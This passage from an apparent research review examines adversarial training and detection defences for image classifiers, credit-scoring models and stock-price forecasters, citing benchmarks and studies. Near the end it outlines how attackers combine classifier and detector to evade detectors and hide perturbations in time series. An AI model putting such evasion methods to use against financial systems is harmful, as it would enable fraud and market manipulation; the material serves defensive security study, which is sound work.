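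For images, researchers have since turned to synthetic data, which here means images that another AI model generates. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used 300 million synthetic images and mixed in one real image for every seven synthetic ones. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations and covered 500 million images, counting repeats. The network reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy.

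The table gives RobustBench's figures for CIFAR-10, all under the same budget or one very close to it.

| Model | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Mądry and colleagues | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 500,000 unlabelled | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Best entry of 2023 | 50 million synthetic | 93.27% | 71.07% |
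| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Clean and robust accuracy rose together, which is encouraging. The extra images explain only part of the gain, because the networks and training methods also improved over these years. The last step used six times as many synthetic images as the one before and added less than three points.

### Where the gains flatten

Bartoldson and colleagues trained more than 200 combinations of network and dataset to find out how far this could go. Their basic formula for the loss is

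loss = A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ + E,

where N is the number of weights in the network, D is the number of training images, and A, B, a and b are constants fitted to the results. Making the network and the dataset larger shrinks the first two terms. E is the loss that remains however large they get. The researchers also let B and E depend on the quality of the synthetic images, since poor images help less.

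The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, even with perfect synthetic images. Approaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. That is up to a billion times the computation used for the 73.71% model. A prediction so far beyond the data is uncertain, but it would have to be wrong by a huge factor for scale alone to be practical.

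Some of the remaining errors may involve images that people can't recognise either. Three members of the team and GPT-4, an AI model from OpenAI, looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that the network misclassified. They could not reliably recognise the labelled object in 727 of them, and some now seemed to show a different one. If people classified all the other images correctly, their average accuracy would be about 90%, close to the predicted ceiling. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49%. The study is small, but its result fits what Tramèr and colleagues found with handwritten digits.

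Progress on the RobustBench leaderboard has since stalled. The 73.71% model was still first in April 2026, two years after its release. A modified version called MeanSparse seemed to beat it with 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack better suited to the modification lowered that to 73.10%. The best entry for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, reaches only 42.66%.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 image models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, against visible alterations such as coloured geometric patterns rather than small changes to pixels. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with an attack success rate about 3 percentage points lower, and a tenfold increase in weights with a rate about 13 points lower. These simple fits partly mix the two effects, because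 larger models also tended to have more data. Careful data selection mattered too, as one of the best models had seen less than a hundredth as many images as others that performed about as well.

Another approach is to use more computation when the model answers, not only when it trains. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that this makes models that handle images and text much more robust, provided their training has prepared them for it. A price model that has to answer within a hundredth of a second has little time for the extra computation.

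### Changes outside the trained budget

Adversarial training prepares a model only for the changes the search was allowed to make. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with a budget of 0.3, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The network was right about 90% of the time against PGD within that budget, but its accuracy fell sharply when the changes were slightly larger.

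A much larger budget does not solve the problem. If the attacker may change every pixel by more than 0.5, they can turn any picture a uniform grey, and no classifier can recover what it showed. A budget for prices has a similar limit, because large enough changes can erase the pattern in the price history that the forecast depends on.

The kind of change matters as well as its size. Protection can carry over from one kind to another. The handwritten-digit network kept some resistance when Mądry and colleagues limited the total change to the picture instead of the change to each pixel. But *Auto-ART* (2026), which tested ten RobustBench models under three measures of distance, reports that using only one measure can hide a model's worst failures. Zimmerli and colleagues trained networks on images covered with coloured patterns. This helped against patterns of a new shape but not against patterns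 in new colours, although a person would hardly regard a colour change as a different attack.

Anyone defending a trading system therefore has to guess what the attacker will do. Training on price changes of up to 0.02% may help against a corrupted feed, but it offers no assurance against a large order, which shifts many features together, or against a false news item.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

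Even on images, protection usually lowers clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10 with the usual budget, the robust models were on average 12.0 points less accurate than the best ordinary model. Much of that gap comes from differences in design. Compared with ordinary models of the same or similar design, the average loss was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. These averages are approximate because about half of the models could only be compared with a related design.

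The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models were only 5.9 points behind the best ordinary model. But they relied heavily on synthetic images, and a bank or trading firm may not be able to do the same with its own data.

Researchers disagree about whether the loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, prove that it is in an invented task where the right answer is +1 or −1. One strong feature matches the answer 95% of the time. Suppose there are also 10,000 weak features, each equal to 0.03 times the answer plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature predicts the answer barely better than chance, but the average of all 10,000 has the right sign more than 99% of the time, so an ordinary model relies on it.

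An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 hardly affects the strong one. The same change moves the average of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03 times the answer, so it now has the wrong sign more than 99% of the time. A model that used only the strong feature would be right 95% of the time, with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a model with a clean error rate of at most q has a robust accuracy of at most

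q × p / (1 − p),

where p is the reliability of the strong feature, here 0.95. With 99% clean accuracy, robust accuracy cannot exceed 19%. With 96%, it cannot exceed 76%.

The limit exists because attacked inputs look exactly like a rare kind of genuine input. In 5% of genuine cases, the strong feature is wrong and the weak ones are right. A model with 99% clean accuracy can get at most a fifth of those cases wrong, so it must follow the weak features in the rest. After the attack, 95% of inputs show the same disagreement, but the strong feature is now right. The model still follows the weak features in at least four fifths of these inputs, so it gets at most a fifth of them right, or 19% of all inputs.

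More data cannot remove this limit, since it applies even to the best possible model. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves similarly, for a simplified version of the networks behind language models, that adversarial training can reduce clean accuracy even with unlimited data. With very little data, it can instead improve clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found this with small sets of handwritten digits, probably because adversarial training stopped the network from relying on accidental details.

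Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) reply in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real images are not like the invented task. In CIFAR-10, the smallest distance they found between images of different classes was 0.21, nearly seven times the usual budget of 0.031. They also prove that if inputs of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is perfectly accurate on clean inputs and under any change smaller than r. Such a change cannot bring an input closer to another class than to its own.

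Yang and colleagues therefore blame current training methods. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 99.8% on training images but only 83.5% on new ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, raised both clean and robust accuracy on photographs of house numbers, but with the same training method it raised only clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) recounts a related view from Preetum Nakkiran, who blames overly simple models. Both explanations leave room for better methods, but proving that a good classifier exists does not show how to train one. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle.

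For price forecasts, the pessimistic argument seems closer to the truth. The reply to it depends on a clear gap between the classes, and market data probably has none, because prices can rise after one minute of trading and fall after an almost identical one. The Ford models, which were right less than 37% of the time, could not separate the classes. Their small advantage over guessing may come from many weak signals rather than any strong feature. If so, adversarial training would teach a model to ignore those signals, which would make its forecasts less accurate even on days when nobody attacks.

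## What happens when financial models are adversarially trained?

Adversarial training has had mixed results on financial models. It made some credit-scoring models much harder to fool with little loss of accuracy, but it ruined others. Tests on price forecasts are rarer, and in the most direct one, the defence made the forecasts worse by about as much as it weakened the attack.

### Retraining a price-prediction model

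Nehemya and colleagues tried a simple form of the defence against their own attack. They took the fixed price change that made their models forecast "up", added it to some of the training examples, kept the original labels and retrained the model. The model should then learn to give the right answer whether or not the change is present.

When altered examples made up 40% of the retraining data, the share of attacked inputs that the model labelled "up" fell from more than 90% to about 70%. But on unaltered data, the share of forecasts that got the direction of the price move right also fell, from almost 70% to just under 60%. Nehemya and colleagues conclude that the retrained model could be making random predictions and that adversarial retraining is unsuitable for trading.

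"Random" is too strong a word for a model that is right almost 60% of the time. Random guesses would be right only 50% of the time, so the model has still learned something. According to an earlier passage in the same paper, a trader can build a profitable strategy on any accuracy above 50%, but that is probably too optimistic once the trader pays transaction costs.

The 70% should also be compared with the roughly 50% that the balanced test sets would give without an attack. Against that baseline, retraining cut the attack's effect from over 40 percentage points to about 20. It also cut the model's advantage over guessing from almost 20 points to just under 10. A firm that used this defence would halve the effect of an attack, but it would lose about half of its forecasting advantage every day, even if no attack ever came.

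Nehemya and colleagues retrained the model on a single change computed in advance, whereas full adversarial training searches for new changes during training. They also tested the retrained model on that same change, so an attacker who computed a fresh one would probably force more than 70% of forecasts. The experiment shows that this simpler version of the defence works poorly, but the full version might give better protection.

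Luszczynski did not adversarially train the model that forecasts 20-day price curves, judging it infeasible to create altered copies of more than 300 ten-year price records. Computation is a more serious obstacle than storage, since a seven-step search makes each round of training take roughly eight times as much computation. Storage should not be the obstacle because the standard method creates altered inputs during training and then discards them.

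### Why weak signals are hard to protect

An invented example shows why a price-prediction model may have to give up accuracy to resist adversarial attacks. The model has 25 independent features, each a random number with a standard deviation of 1. Each feature averages +0.025 before a price rise and −0.025 before a fall. Rises and falls are equally common.

One feature alone predicts the direction 51% of the time. The best classifier adds up all 25 and answers "up" when the total is positive. Before a rise, the total averages 25 × 0.025 = 0.625, with a standard deviation of √25 = 5. The classifier is therefore right with probability

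Φ(0.625 / 5) = Φ(0.125) ≈ 55%,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a number drawn from the standard bell curve is below z.

In this example, each feature averages 0.025 before a price rise and −0.025 before a fall. An attacker who can shift each feature by up to 0.025 can bring both averages to zero by subtracting 0.025 before a rise and adding 0.025 before a fall. The inputs then have the same distribution in both cases, so no classifier can exceed 50% accuracy, however it was trained.

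For n features that average ±m, and an attack of size e no larger than m, the best possible result is

accuracy under attack = Φ((m − e) × √n).

The table applies this formula to three versions of the example.

| Number of features | Average of each feature | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy after a shift of 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±0.025 | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| 10,000 | ±0.025 | 99.4% | 50.0% |
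| 25 | ±0.6 | 99.9% | 99.8% |

The attacker's shift barely affects a model with strong features. A model with 10,000 weak features is almost perfect on ordinary inputs but loses all its accuracy under the shift. Robustness therefore depends on how strong each feature is relative to the attacker's budget, and high clean accuracy does not guarantee it. These numbers are only an illustration, because real market features are not independent and probably differ in strength.

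The example also assumes that the attacker knows which way the price will move, and therefore whether to add or subtract. Ordinary adversarial training makes the same assumption, since it uses the right answer to search for the most harmful change. Anyone who had that knowledge could trade on it instead. A more realistic attacker wants the model to answer "up" and adds the same shift every time. In the version with 25 weak features, a constant shift of 0.025 raises the share of "up" answers only from 50% to 55%, and raising it to 92% takes a shift of about 0.28.

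Defending against even this weaker attacker reduces clean accuracy. Suppose the 25 features average ±0.088, which makes the best classifier right 67% of the time, about as often as the models of Nehemya and colleagues. Adding about 0.31 to every feature then makes the model answer "up" 92% of the time. The defender can require the features to sum to a higher total before the model answers "up". Raising that total from zero to about 4.8 reduces "up" answers under attack to 70%, but clean accuracy drops to 61% because the model misses many real rises.

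That is close to the result of the retraining test. Much of the accuracy loss that Nehemya and colleagues saw may therefore be a normal result of defending a weak signal, and a better training method might not reverse it. A defender who knew that the shift was present could subtract it and lose no accuracy, but a defender usually doesn't know when an attack is under way.

### Training for better forecasts

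Adversarial training has also made stock forecasts more accurate. In *Enhancing Stock Movement Prediction with Adversarial Training*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2018) used it to improve predictions on new data, not to stop an attacker. They had found that a neural network kept improving on its training data while its error on new data only fluctuated. They thought the network had memorised the exact prices it saw, although slightly different prices could just as easily have occurred.

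They therefore trained the network to give the same answer after small changes. Searching for the worst change to each day's prices would have taken too long, so they instead altered the network's last internal layer before the forecast. At each training step, the program calculates the direction in which a small change to this layer would raise the error most, makes that change, and trains the network on both the original and the altered version.

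Directional accuracy rose from 54.9% to 57.2% on 88 heavily traded US stocks, and from 51.9% to 53.1% on a second set of 50 stocks. Random changes helped less, giving 55.1% and 52.4%. Feng and colleagues left out days on which the price hardly moved, which are presumably the hardest to forecast. Accuracies of 52% to 57% on the remaining days suggest that the signal in daily prices is weak.

The gain in accuracy doesn't conflict with the invented example, in which the defender already knows the best classifier and any protection lowers its accuracy. A real network learns from limited data, where adversarial training can improve accuracy, as it did with small sets of handwritten digits. Feng and colleagues also tried several sizes of change and kept the one that gave the best forecasts. Someone preparing for an attack would have to match the size to what the attacker can do, even if the forecasts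 got worse.

In the only robustness test, the ordinary network's relative loss of accuracy under attack was 4.3 times that of the adversarially trained network. But the attack again changed values in the last internal layer, which no outsider can reach. A real attacker has to change prices, and the earlier layers might turn a tiny change in prices into a large internal one. Training could also have improved the test result by making the network's internal values larger, so that a change of fixed size mattered less. The result is therefore weak evidence of security against a corrupted feed or misleading orders.

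### Training against hostile markets

*Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact* (Yang and Xu, 2026) trains a market maker against an opposing program in a simulated market. Before each round of training, the opposing program picks the conditions that hurt the market maker most: how fast the price drifts, how many orders arrive, whether one trade tends to set off others, and how far each trade moves the price.

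Yang and Xu measure performance by the average of the worst 10% of outcomes, in the simulation's currency. In a harsh market with a strong upward drift, a market maker trained only under standard conditions lost an average of 4.9 in those outcomes, while theirs gained 10.7. Their market maker also did better under standard conditions, gaining 14.6 against 3.9.

It is hard to tell how much of this came from the adversary, because the new market maker also has a network with memory. An earlier adversarial method without that network gained 4.5 in the harsh market, but under standard conditions it gained 8.2, less than the 9.4 gained by a market maker trained on randomly varied markets.

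*Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to funds that track commodities, currencies and stock indices. An opposing program alters economic indicators such as interest rates and inflation, and a neural network turns these into artificial price histories. The trading program has to make money on those histories without knowing the true state of the economy. Xia and colleagues report that, on nine funds, it earned higher profits with lower risk than nine other methods, and did better in extreme events such as the COVID pandemic.

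Both studies prepare a program for bad markets, which is useful, but neither tests it against an attacker who wants it to make a particular wrong decision. Prices in the training markets fall because the simulated economy is in trouble, so the program should react. An attacker would instead create signs of trouble in a healthy market. A program that has learned to react quickly to a downturn might be easier to fool with a fake one, though nobody seems to have tested this. Yang and Xu's market maker would be a poor test case because it decides how far from the current price to trade using only the time and the number of shares it holds. An attacker could still give it a false current price, but it uses no price patterns or order-book features that could be falsified.

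### Credit scoring

A loan applicant trying to fool a lender's model can misstate some fields on a form but can't change others, such as records the lender keeps. The fields also have to agree with one another. For instance, the monthly payment has to follow from the loan amount, interest rate and term. These restrictions give lenders an advantage over defenders of price-prediction models.

Data of this kind, with one row per applicant and one column per field, is called tabular. Adversarial training is the most common defence for tabular models, according to the 2025 review *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*.

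The most thorough test of adversarial training on credit data is *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024). It uses 1.2 million loans from the US lending platform Lending Club. Borrowers failed to repay about 20% of them, and the models have to predict which, so that the lender can reject those applications. The attacker alters applications but cannot change the 19 features that Lending Club controls. An altered application counts as a failed attack if it breaks any of about ten rules that link the other features. The attack combines a gradient search with a genetic algorithm, which generates many altered applications, keeps the best and recombines them.

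The researchers attacked only bad loans that the model had correctly rejected, since a bad loan that the model already approves needs no attack. The table shows the share of bad loans that each of five neural networks rejected, before and after adversarial training.

| Network | Ordinary training, no attack | Adversarial training, no attack | Ordinary training, attacked | Adversarial training, attacked |
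|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 73.9% | 7.9% | 70.3% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 69.5% | 0.0% | 63.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 65.5% | 2.4% | 10.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 15.6% | 53.6% | 12.1% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Adversarial training worked very well for TabTransformer and RLN. Without it, an attacker could get nearly every bad loan approved. With it, the attacker could win approval for very few of the loans the model had rejected. VIME gained little. STG, which had been fairly robust, became much worse, and TabNet approved every applicant.

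Part of TabTransformer's success came from rejecting more applicants of every kind. The table covers only bad loans, but the share of good loans wrongly rejected can be calculated from the overall accuracy that Simonetto and colleagues report. That share rose from about 38% to 45% for TabTransformer but only from about 37% to 39% for RLN, so RLN gained its protection with a much smaller increase in wrongful rejections. Both models were already rejecting more than a third of good loans before adversarial training.

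A model's overall accuracy can also rise when the model fails. Since borrowers repaid about 80% of the loans, the TabNet model that approved everyone was right 80% of the time, up from 66% before adversarial training. When the researchers added artificial loans from one of their data generators, TabNet instead rejected everyone, which made it immune to attacks meant to get bad loans approved but useless to lenders.

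These collapses may be partly repairable. A credit model gives each applicant a score, and the lender picks a cut-off. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random bad loan as riskier than a random good one, and guessing would give 0.5. It fell only from 0.71 to 0.68 for STG and from 0.72 to 0.66 for TabNet. Both models could still rank applicants, so a different cut-off might make them useful again, though not necessarily robust.

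Before the defence, all five networks had almost the same AUC, so ordinary testing could not show which ones the defence would help. Simonetto and colleagues also found that attacks that ignore the rules linking the fields give misleading estimates of a model's robustness. A lender therefore has to test each model separately, with an attack that produces valid applications.

The signal in this data is stronger than in most price forecasts but still moderate. An AUC of 0.72 means that a model ranks a bad loan and a good one in the wrong order more than a quarter of the time. The good results for RLN therefore can't come only from a strong signal. A likely reason is that the attacker can't change some of the fields.

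The dataset also leaves out the applicants Lending Club turned down, who have the strongest motive to cheat, because it contains only approved loans. Zeng and colleagues complain more broadly that researchers still validate many financial defences on simplified benchmarks rather than under real operating conditions.

### Attacks that the defender did not train on

Applicants who lie on a form probably don't use gradients to choose their false answers. They may simply enter a much higher income. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) tested whether protection against one kind of change carries over to another. They also used Lending Club loans, and limited every attack to fields that applicants can alter.

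The researchers compared logistic regression, a simple neural network and a transformer, which is a more complex network. Three of their four attacks use gradients: one takes a single large step, PGD takes repeated small steps, and DeepFool looks for the smallest change that flips a decision. The fourth, salt-and-pepper noise, makes abrupt changes without using information from the model. The researchers trained models on each attack and tested them against all four.

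Training on one gradient attack protected well against the others but only weakly against the noise. Training on a mixture of attacks gave the most balanced protection and kept accuracy on unaltered applications. Niewzwaag and colleagues conclude that testing with a single attack overstates how safe a model is. The mixture helps against the kinds of change the defender thought of, but an applicant who knows about the defence can still look for another kind.

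A smaller study, Baviskar's *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025), found less benefit. An attack lowered a credit model's AUC from 0.735 to 0.658, and adversarial training raised the AUC under attack only to 0.666, recovering about a tenth of the loss. Baviskar nevertheless writes in the summary that adversarial training recovers a substantial part of it.

The predicted probabilities did become more reliable under attack. The average gap between predicted and actual default rates shrank from 8 percentage points to 3, which matters to a lender that uses these probabilities to set interest rates. But this result deserves much less weight than the Lending Club benchmark, because it comes from one independent researcher who used a fairly weak ten-step attack and a dataset the paper does not name, and the reference list contains a placeholder.

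### Counting the attacker's money

A mathematical distance is a poor measure of what a fraudster can do. Switching from an Android phone to an iPhone has no obvious size, but it does have a price. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, therefore set the perturbation budget in money. If changing field i costs cᵢ, the attacker may make any set of changes for which

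c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ e,

where e is now the most that the attacker will spend.

The experiments used about 600,000 card transactions, where the attacker could change the card type, the email domain and the device, and 300,000 home-loan applications, where the attacker could change 28 of 33 fields. The attacker could query the model freely and see its scores, which a real bank might prevent. Against undefended models, a successful attack on the fraud data earned about $10 to $125 on average, depending on the model. On home loans, it earned $400,000 to $600,000, presumably because the attacker gains the whole loan.

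Kireev and colleagues then adapted adversarial training to these costs. When the defender guessed the attacker's budget correctly, the attacker could make a substantial profit only by spending more than that budget. When the defender prepared for a budget of $10 and the attacker had $1,000, the attacker made a large profit. The defender does not need exact prices, only a lower bound on the attacker's true costs. Preparing for too large a budget also hurt the defender, because fraud models trained against a budget of $30 were so inaccurate that the bank would have done better to ignore the three fields.

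A single budget for every case also doesn't account for how much the attacker stands to gain. A fraudster won't spend $100 to disguise a $50 theft but will spend it to disguise a $2,000 one. Training against a fixed budget of $30 wastes effort on small thefts that nobody would bother to disguise and leaves the model vulnerable to large ones. On home loans, where the amounts vary widely, fixed-budget training gave little protection against a profit-seeking attacker, and for some models it increased the attacker's profit.

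The remedy that Kireev and colleagues propose is to give each case its own budget,

e(x) = g(x) − τ, or zero if this is negative,

where g(x) is what the attacker gains from case x and τ is the smallest profit that would make an attack worthwhile. With τ at $50, the model must resist up to $1,950 of changes on a $2,000 theft and can ignore the $50 one. This defence worked against attackers who wanted profit and also against those who simply had a fixed amount to spend. Even with τ set at $1 million for home loans, it cut the attack success rate by 40% without affecting accuracy.

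Banks can't apply this training method directly to every model because it needs gradients, and the decision trees many banks use to score credit have none. The attack doesn't need gradients and also worked on tree-based models. Other researchers have developed training methods for trees, but Kireev and colleagues point out that these limit changes to each field separately and so don't account for the total cost of an attack.

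They also compare every defence with a model that ignores all the fields an attacker can change. This model is immune to these attacks, so adversarial training is worthwhile only if it gives better accuracy. On the fraud data, ignoring the three fields lowered accuracy from 75.5% to 68.5%, which might be acceptable in exchange for complete protection. On home loans, it lowered accuracy from 68.0% to 55.6%, not far above guessing, because most of the useful information was in fields that applicants could change. Price forecasting is a more extreme case, because an attacker who controls the data feed can change every price, and a model that ignored all of them would have nothing to forecast from.

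## Can altered market data be detected and filtered out?

Detectors often catch altered data, but they usually fail against attacks designed to evade them. On stock prices, they have struggled even with attacks that were not designed to do so. Tests are also scarce, and Zeng and colleagues note that the studies they review on attacks against price forecasts and transaction records do not yet include effective detection or defence.

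A detector checks each input before it reaches the price-prediction model, which stays unchanged. If the detector flags an input, the trading system can discard it, skip the forecast or alert a person.

### Two kinds of detector

One way to build a detector is to train it on known attacks. The defender makes altered copies of genuine inputs, labels both and trains a classifier to tell them apart. This works best when new attacks resemble the ones used in training.

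The alternative is to model normal data and flag whatever departs from it, which requires no examples of attacks. A simple version flags any price that moves much further in a minute than recent prices did. According to Nehemya and colleagues, some trading systems already filter out abnormal changes because errors in market data are common, and their attacker kept the alterations small partly to pass such filters. Tokgoz and colleagues describe more elaborate versions that reduce a series to a few summary numbers and look for outliers among them. Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025) report in *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data* that one detector of this type reached up to 97% accuracy against two standard attacks on a public collection of time series. A detector that models normal data might catch a new kind of attack, but it may also flag a genuine market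 crash.

### Two tests on stock prices

Nehemya and colleagues trained two detectors, a nearest-neighbour model and a neural network, to recognise their own fixed price change. The nearest-neighbour detector labels an input according to the most similar examples in its training data. The researchers added the change to 10% of the training examples and to 10% of the inputs in each of six weekly test sets.

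The nearest-neighbour detector failed to find the altered inputs. The neural network found more of them but raised so many false alarms that the researchers call it unreliable. Both got worse over time, so a defender would have to retrain them every few weeks. A more complex detector might do better but would slow down a high-speed trading system.

These results are weaker evidence against detection than they seem, because the test made little use of the defender's knowledge of the exact change. The detectors learned from the same 120 samples that the attacker had used to compute the change, so only about 12 training examples contained it. A defender who knew the change could have added it to months of old prices and produced thousands of examples.

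Luszczynski trained a neural network to spot attacks on the 20-day price forecasts. One attack changed the slope between the forecast's first and last points, and another changed the slope of its line of best fit. For a third set of inputs, Luszczynski trained a generative network, a model that produces artificial data, to imitate a real stock while raising the forecast.

| Altered inputs | Accuracy | Reported specificity | Implied accuracy on the other class |
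|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint slope attack | 52.1% | 27.8% | 76.4% |
| Best-fit slope attack | 56.3% | 26.4% | 86.1% |
| Generative network | 92.8% | 92.7% | 93.0% |

Specificity normally means the share of genuine inputs that a detector lets through. By that definition, the detector wrongly flagged 72% of genuine inputs in the first test. But Luszczynski presents the low specificity as evidence that attacks get past the detector, which makes sense only if specificity here means the share of altered inputs caught. The last column can be calculated from the other figures because Luszczynski also reports an agreement score that implies equal numbers of genuine and altered inputs.

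For the endpoint attack, the detector flagged either 76% of altered inputs and 72% of genuine ones, or 28% and 24%, depending on the reading. Both readings make an alarm only four percentage points more likely for altered inputs. The percentages are also consistent with a test on 72 genuine and 72 altered price records, one pair for each stock that Luszczynski set aside for testing. With so few records, an accuracy of 52% or 56% is not clearly better than chance.

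The 93% result is probably due more to a faulty attack than to a good detector. The generative network kept producing nearly the same price path, with a large early rise followed by a steep fall, which made its output easy to recognise.

### Does a detector have to forecast prices?

Nehemya and colleagues suggest that detection failed because a detector has to model and predict the market's normal behaviour, which is already difficult for the trading system as a whole. If so, a firm that could build a good detector would have little need for one, because it could already model the market well. But a detector only has to separate altered data from genuine data, which doesn't require predicting whether the price will rise.

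In one version of an invented market with 25 independent features, the best forecaster is right 67% of the time, and the attacker adds 0.31 to every feature to make the forecaster answer "up".

If a defender knows this change, the best test is to add up the features and flag any input whose total exceeds a threshold. Genuine totals average +2.2 or −2.2, with a standard deviation of 5, and the attack raises them by 7.75. A threshold of 12.6 flags 1% of genuine inputs but only 19% of altered ones. Lowering it to 9 flags 5% of genuine inputs and 41% of altered ones.

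If the features average zero before both rises and falls, forecasting becomes impossible, but detection gets slightly easier, and the detector catches 22% of altered inputs at a 1% false-positive rate. So in this example, noise limits the detector, not the difficulty of forecasting. The forecast depends on a weak signal, so the attacker can flip it with a change that is small compared with the ordinary variation in the data. Alterations to real market data may be easier to find, because they can leave traces in features that the forecaster ignores.

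The explanation is still partly right, since a detector needs a measure of how much prices normally vary. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) measured one-minute returns for five Nasdaq stocks on a day in 2012. One return did not help predict the next, but large moves tended to follow large moves. The size of price moves is therefore easier to predict than their direction, which should help a detector. It also means that a threshold set in a calm week may be wrong in a turbulent one, which could be one reason the detectors of Nehemya and colleagues got worse over time.

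### When attacks are rare

Even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose an attacker alters 1 window of data in 10,000, and a detector catches 95% of altered windows but also flags 1% of genuine ones. In a million windows, it would catch 95 of the 100 altered ones and wrongly flag 9,999 of the 999,900 genuine ones. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms would be real, or fewer than 1 in 100.

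In general, if r is the share of altered windows, c the share of those that the detector catches and f the false-positive rate, then

share of alarms that are real = rc / (rc + (1 − r)f).

The table applies this formula to the same detector.

| Share of windows altered | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.0% |
| 10% | 91.3% |
| 1% | 49.0% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% |

Luszczynski tested with half the inputs altered, and Nehemya and colleagues with a tenth. A detector can do well in such tests and still be nearly useless where altered data is much rarer, because most of its alarms would be false. If 1 window in 10,000 is altered, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.0095%, or 1 in 10,500, for half of the alarms to be real. A test with 72 genuine records is too small to measure a rate that low.

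How much false alarms matter depends on how the firm responds to them. If its system skips the forecast after each alarm, the firm would lose 1% of its forecasts to false alarms, which it might accept. But if a person has to investigate each alarm, a firm that follows 500 stocks minute by minute would face about 1,950 false alarms a day. False alarms would probably also cluster in turbulent hours, when genuine prices look least normal and a trader may most need a forecast.

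A firm could wait for several alarms in a row before acting, since an attack that lasts several minutes should set off several. But neighbouring windows share most of their data, so false alarms would also come in runs, and waiting would rule out fewer of them than the firm might expect. It would also give the attacker a few minutes to profit.

### Attackers who know about the detector

The strongest evidence on adaptive attackers comes from images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers, first using attacks that weren't designed to evade them. Two detectors trained on altered images caught about 98% of altered handwritten digits. On the more varied photographs of CIFAR-10, the same approach caught 70% of attacks but also flagged 40% of genuine images. Detection seems to work best on clean, regular data, so it may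 work less well on market prices.

Some of the success in detecting altered images of digits came from a quirk of the dataset. One detector, which used a statistical summary of normal images, worked because the borders of digit images are nearly always blank and the attacks left faint marks there. An attacker who knows this can avoid changing the border.

Carlini and Wagner then attacked each detector directly. For a detector that is itself a neural network, the method works as follows:

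1. The attacker combines the classifier and the detector into one network. Its possible answers are the ordinary classes and one extra class, "altered".
2. A gradient search looks for the smallest change that makes the combined network give the class the attacker wants.
3. If the search succeeds, the input has fooled both parts at once, because a suspicious detector would have produced the answer "altered".

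Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten defences they tested by adjusting their attack to each one. Against the two detectors that had caught 98% of altered digits, the adjusted attack succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than before.

Keeping the detector secret did not help much. In one test, the attacker knew the type of detector but had to train a copy on separate data, and the attack still succeeded 98% of the time. An attacker in a financial market could probably do the same, since anyone can buy price histories similar to the defender's.

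The best of the ten detectors ran the classifier 30 times with random parts switched off and flagged an input if the answers varied too much. It still caught 60% of altered inputs in the first attack designed against it. A better-designed attack succeeded 98% of the time, but it needed changes to photographs that were about five times as large, though still invisible to people. On a price feed, a similar increase would turn a change of 0.02% into one of 0.1%, which might be harder to pass off as an ordinary data error.

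Time series might seem easier to protect than images, because a standard attack often leaves jagged marks that a person can see on a chart. Sokerin and colleagues tested this on six datasets, which cover subjects such as electricity use and hand movements, with four types of neural network. They trained each detector on strong attacks first and then on progressively weaker ones, so that it learned to notice small changes. Their attacker then looked for a change that increased

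L(f(x), y) − α log D(x),

where L is the classifier's loss, D(x) is the detector's estimate of the probability that x is altered, and α sets how much the attacker cares about hiding.

The researchers scored concealment from 0 to 1, with higher scores for attacks that the detector handled worse. Adding the second term raised the average concealment score from 0.24 to 0.88, while damage to the classifier, measured on a similar scale, fell only from 0.86 to 0.74.

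This attacker had full access to the detector, and the researchers picked the best result from many settings for each attack. They also did not retrain the detectors on the concealed attacks. Concealment worked poorly for an attack that could only query the model, without access to gradients. The datasets contain no market prices, but attacks would probably be easier to hide in a noisier series.

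### Detection and robust classification

Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector robust to changes of size e can be turned into a classifier robust to changes of size e/2. This limits how much easier detection can be than robust classification, even though the defender only has to notice that something is wrong and doesn't have to recover the right answer.

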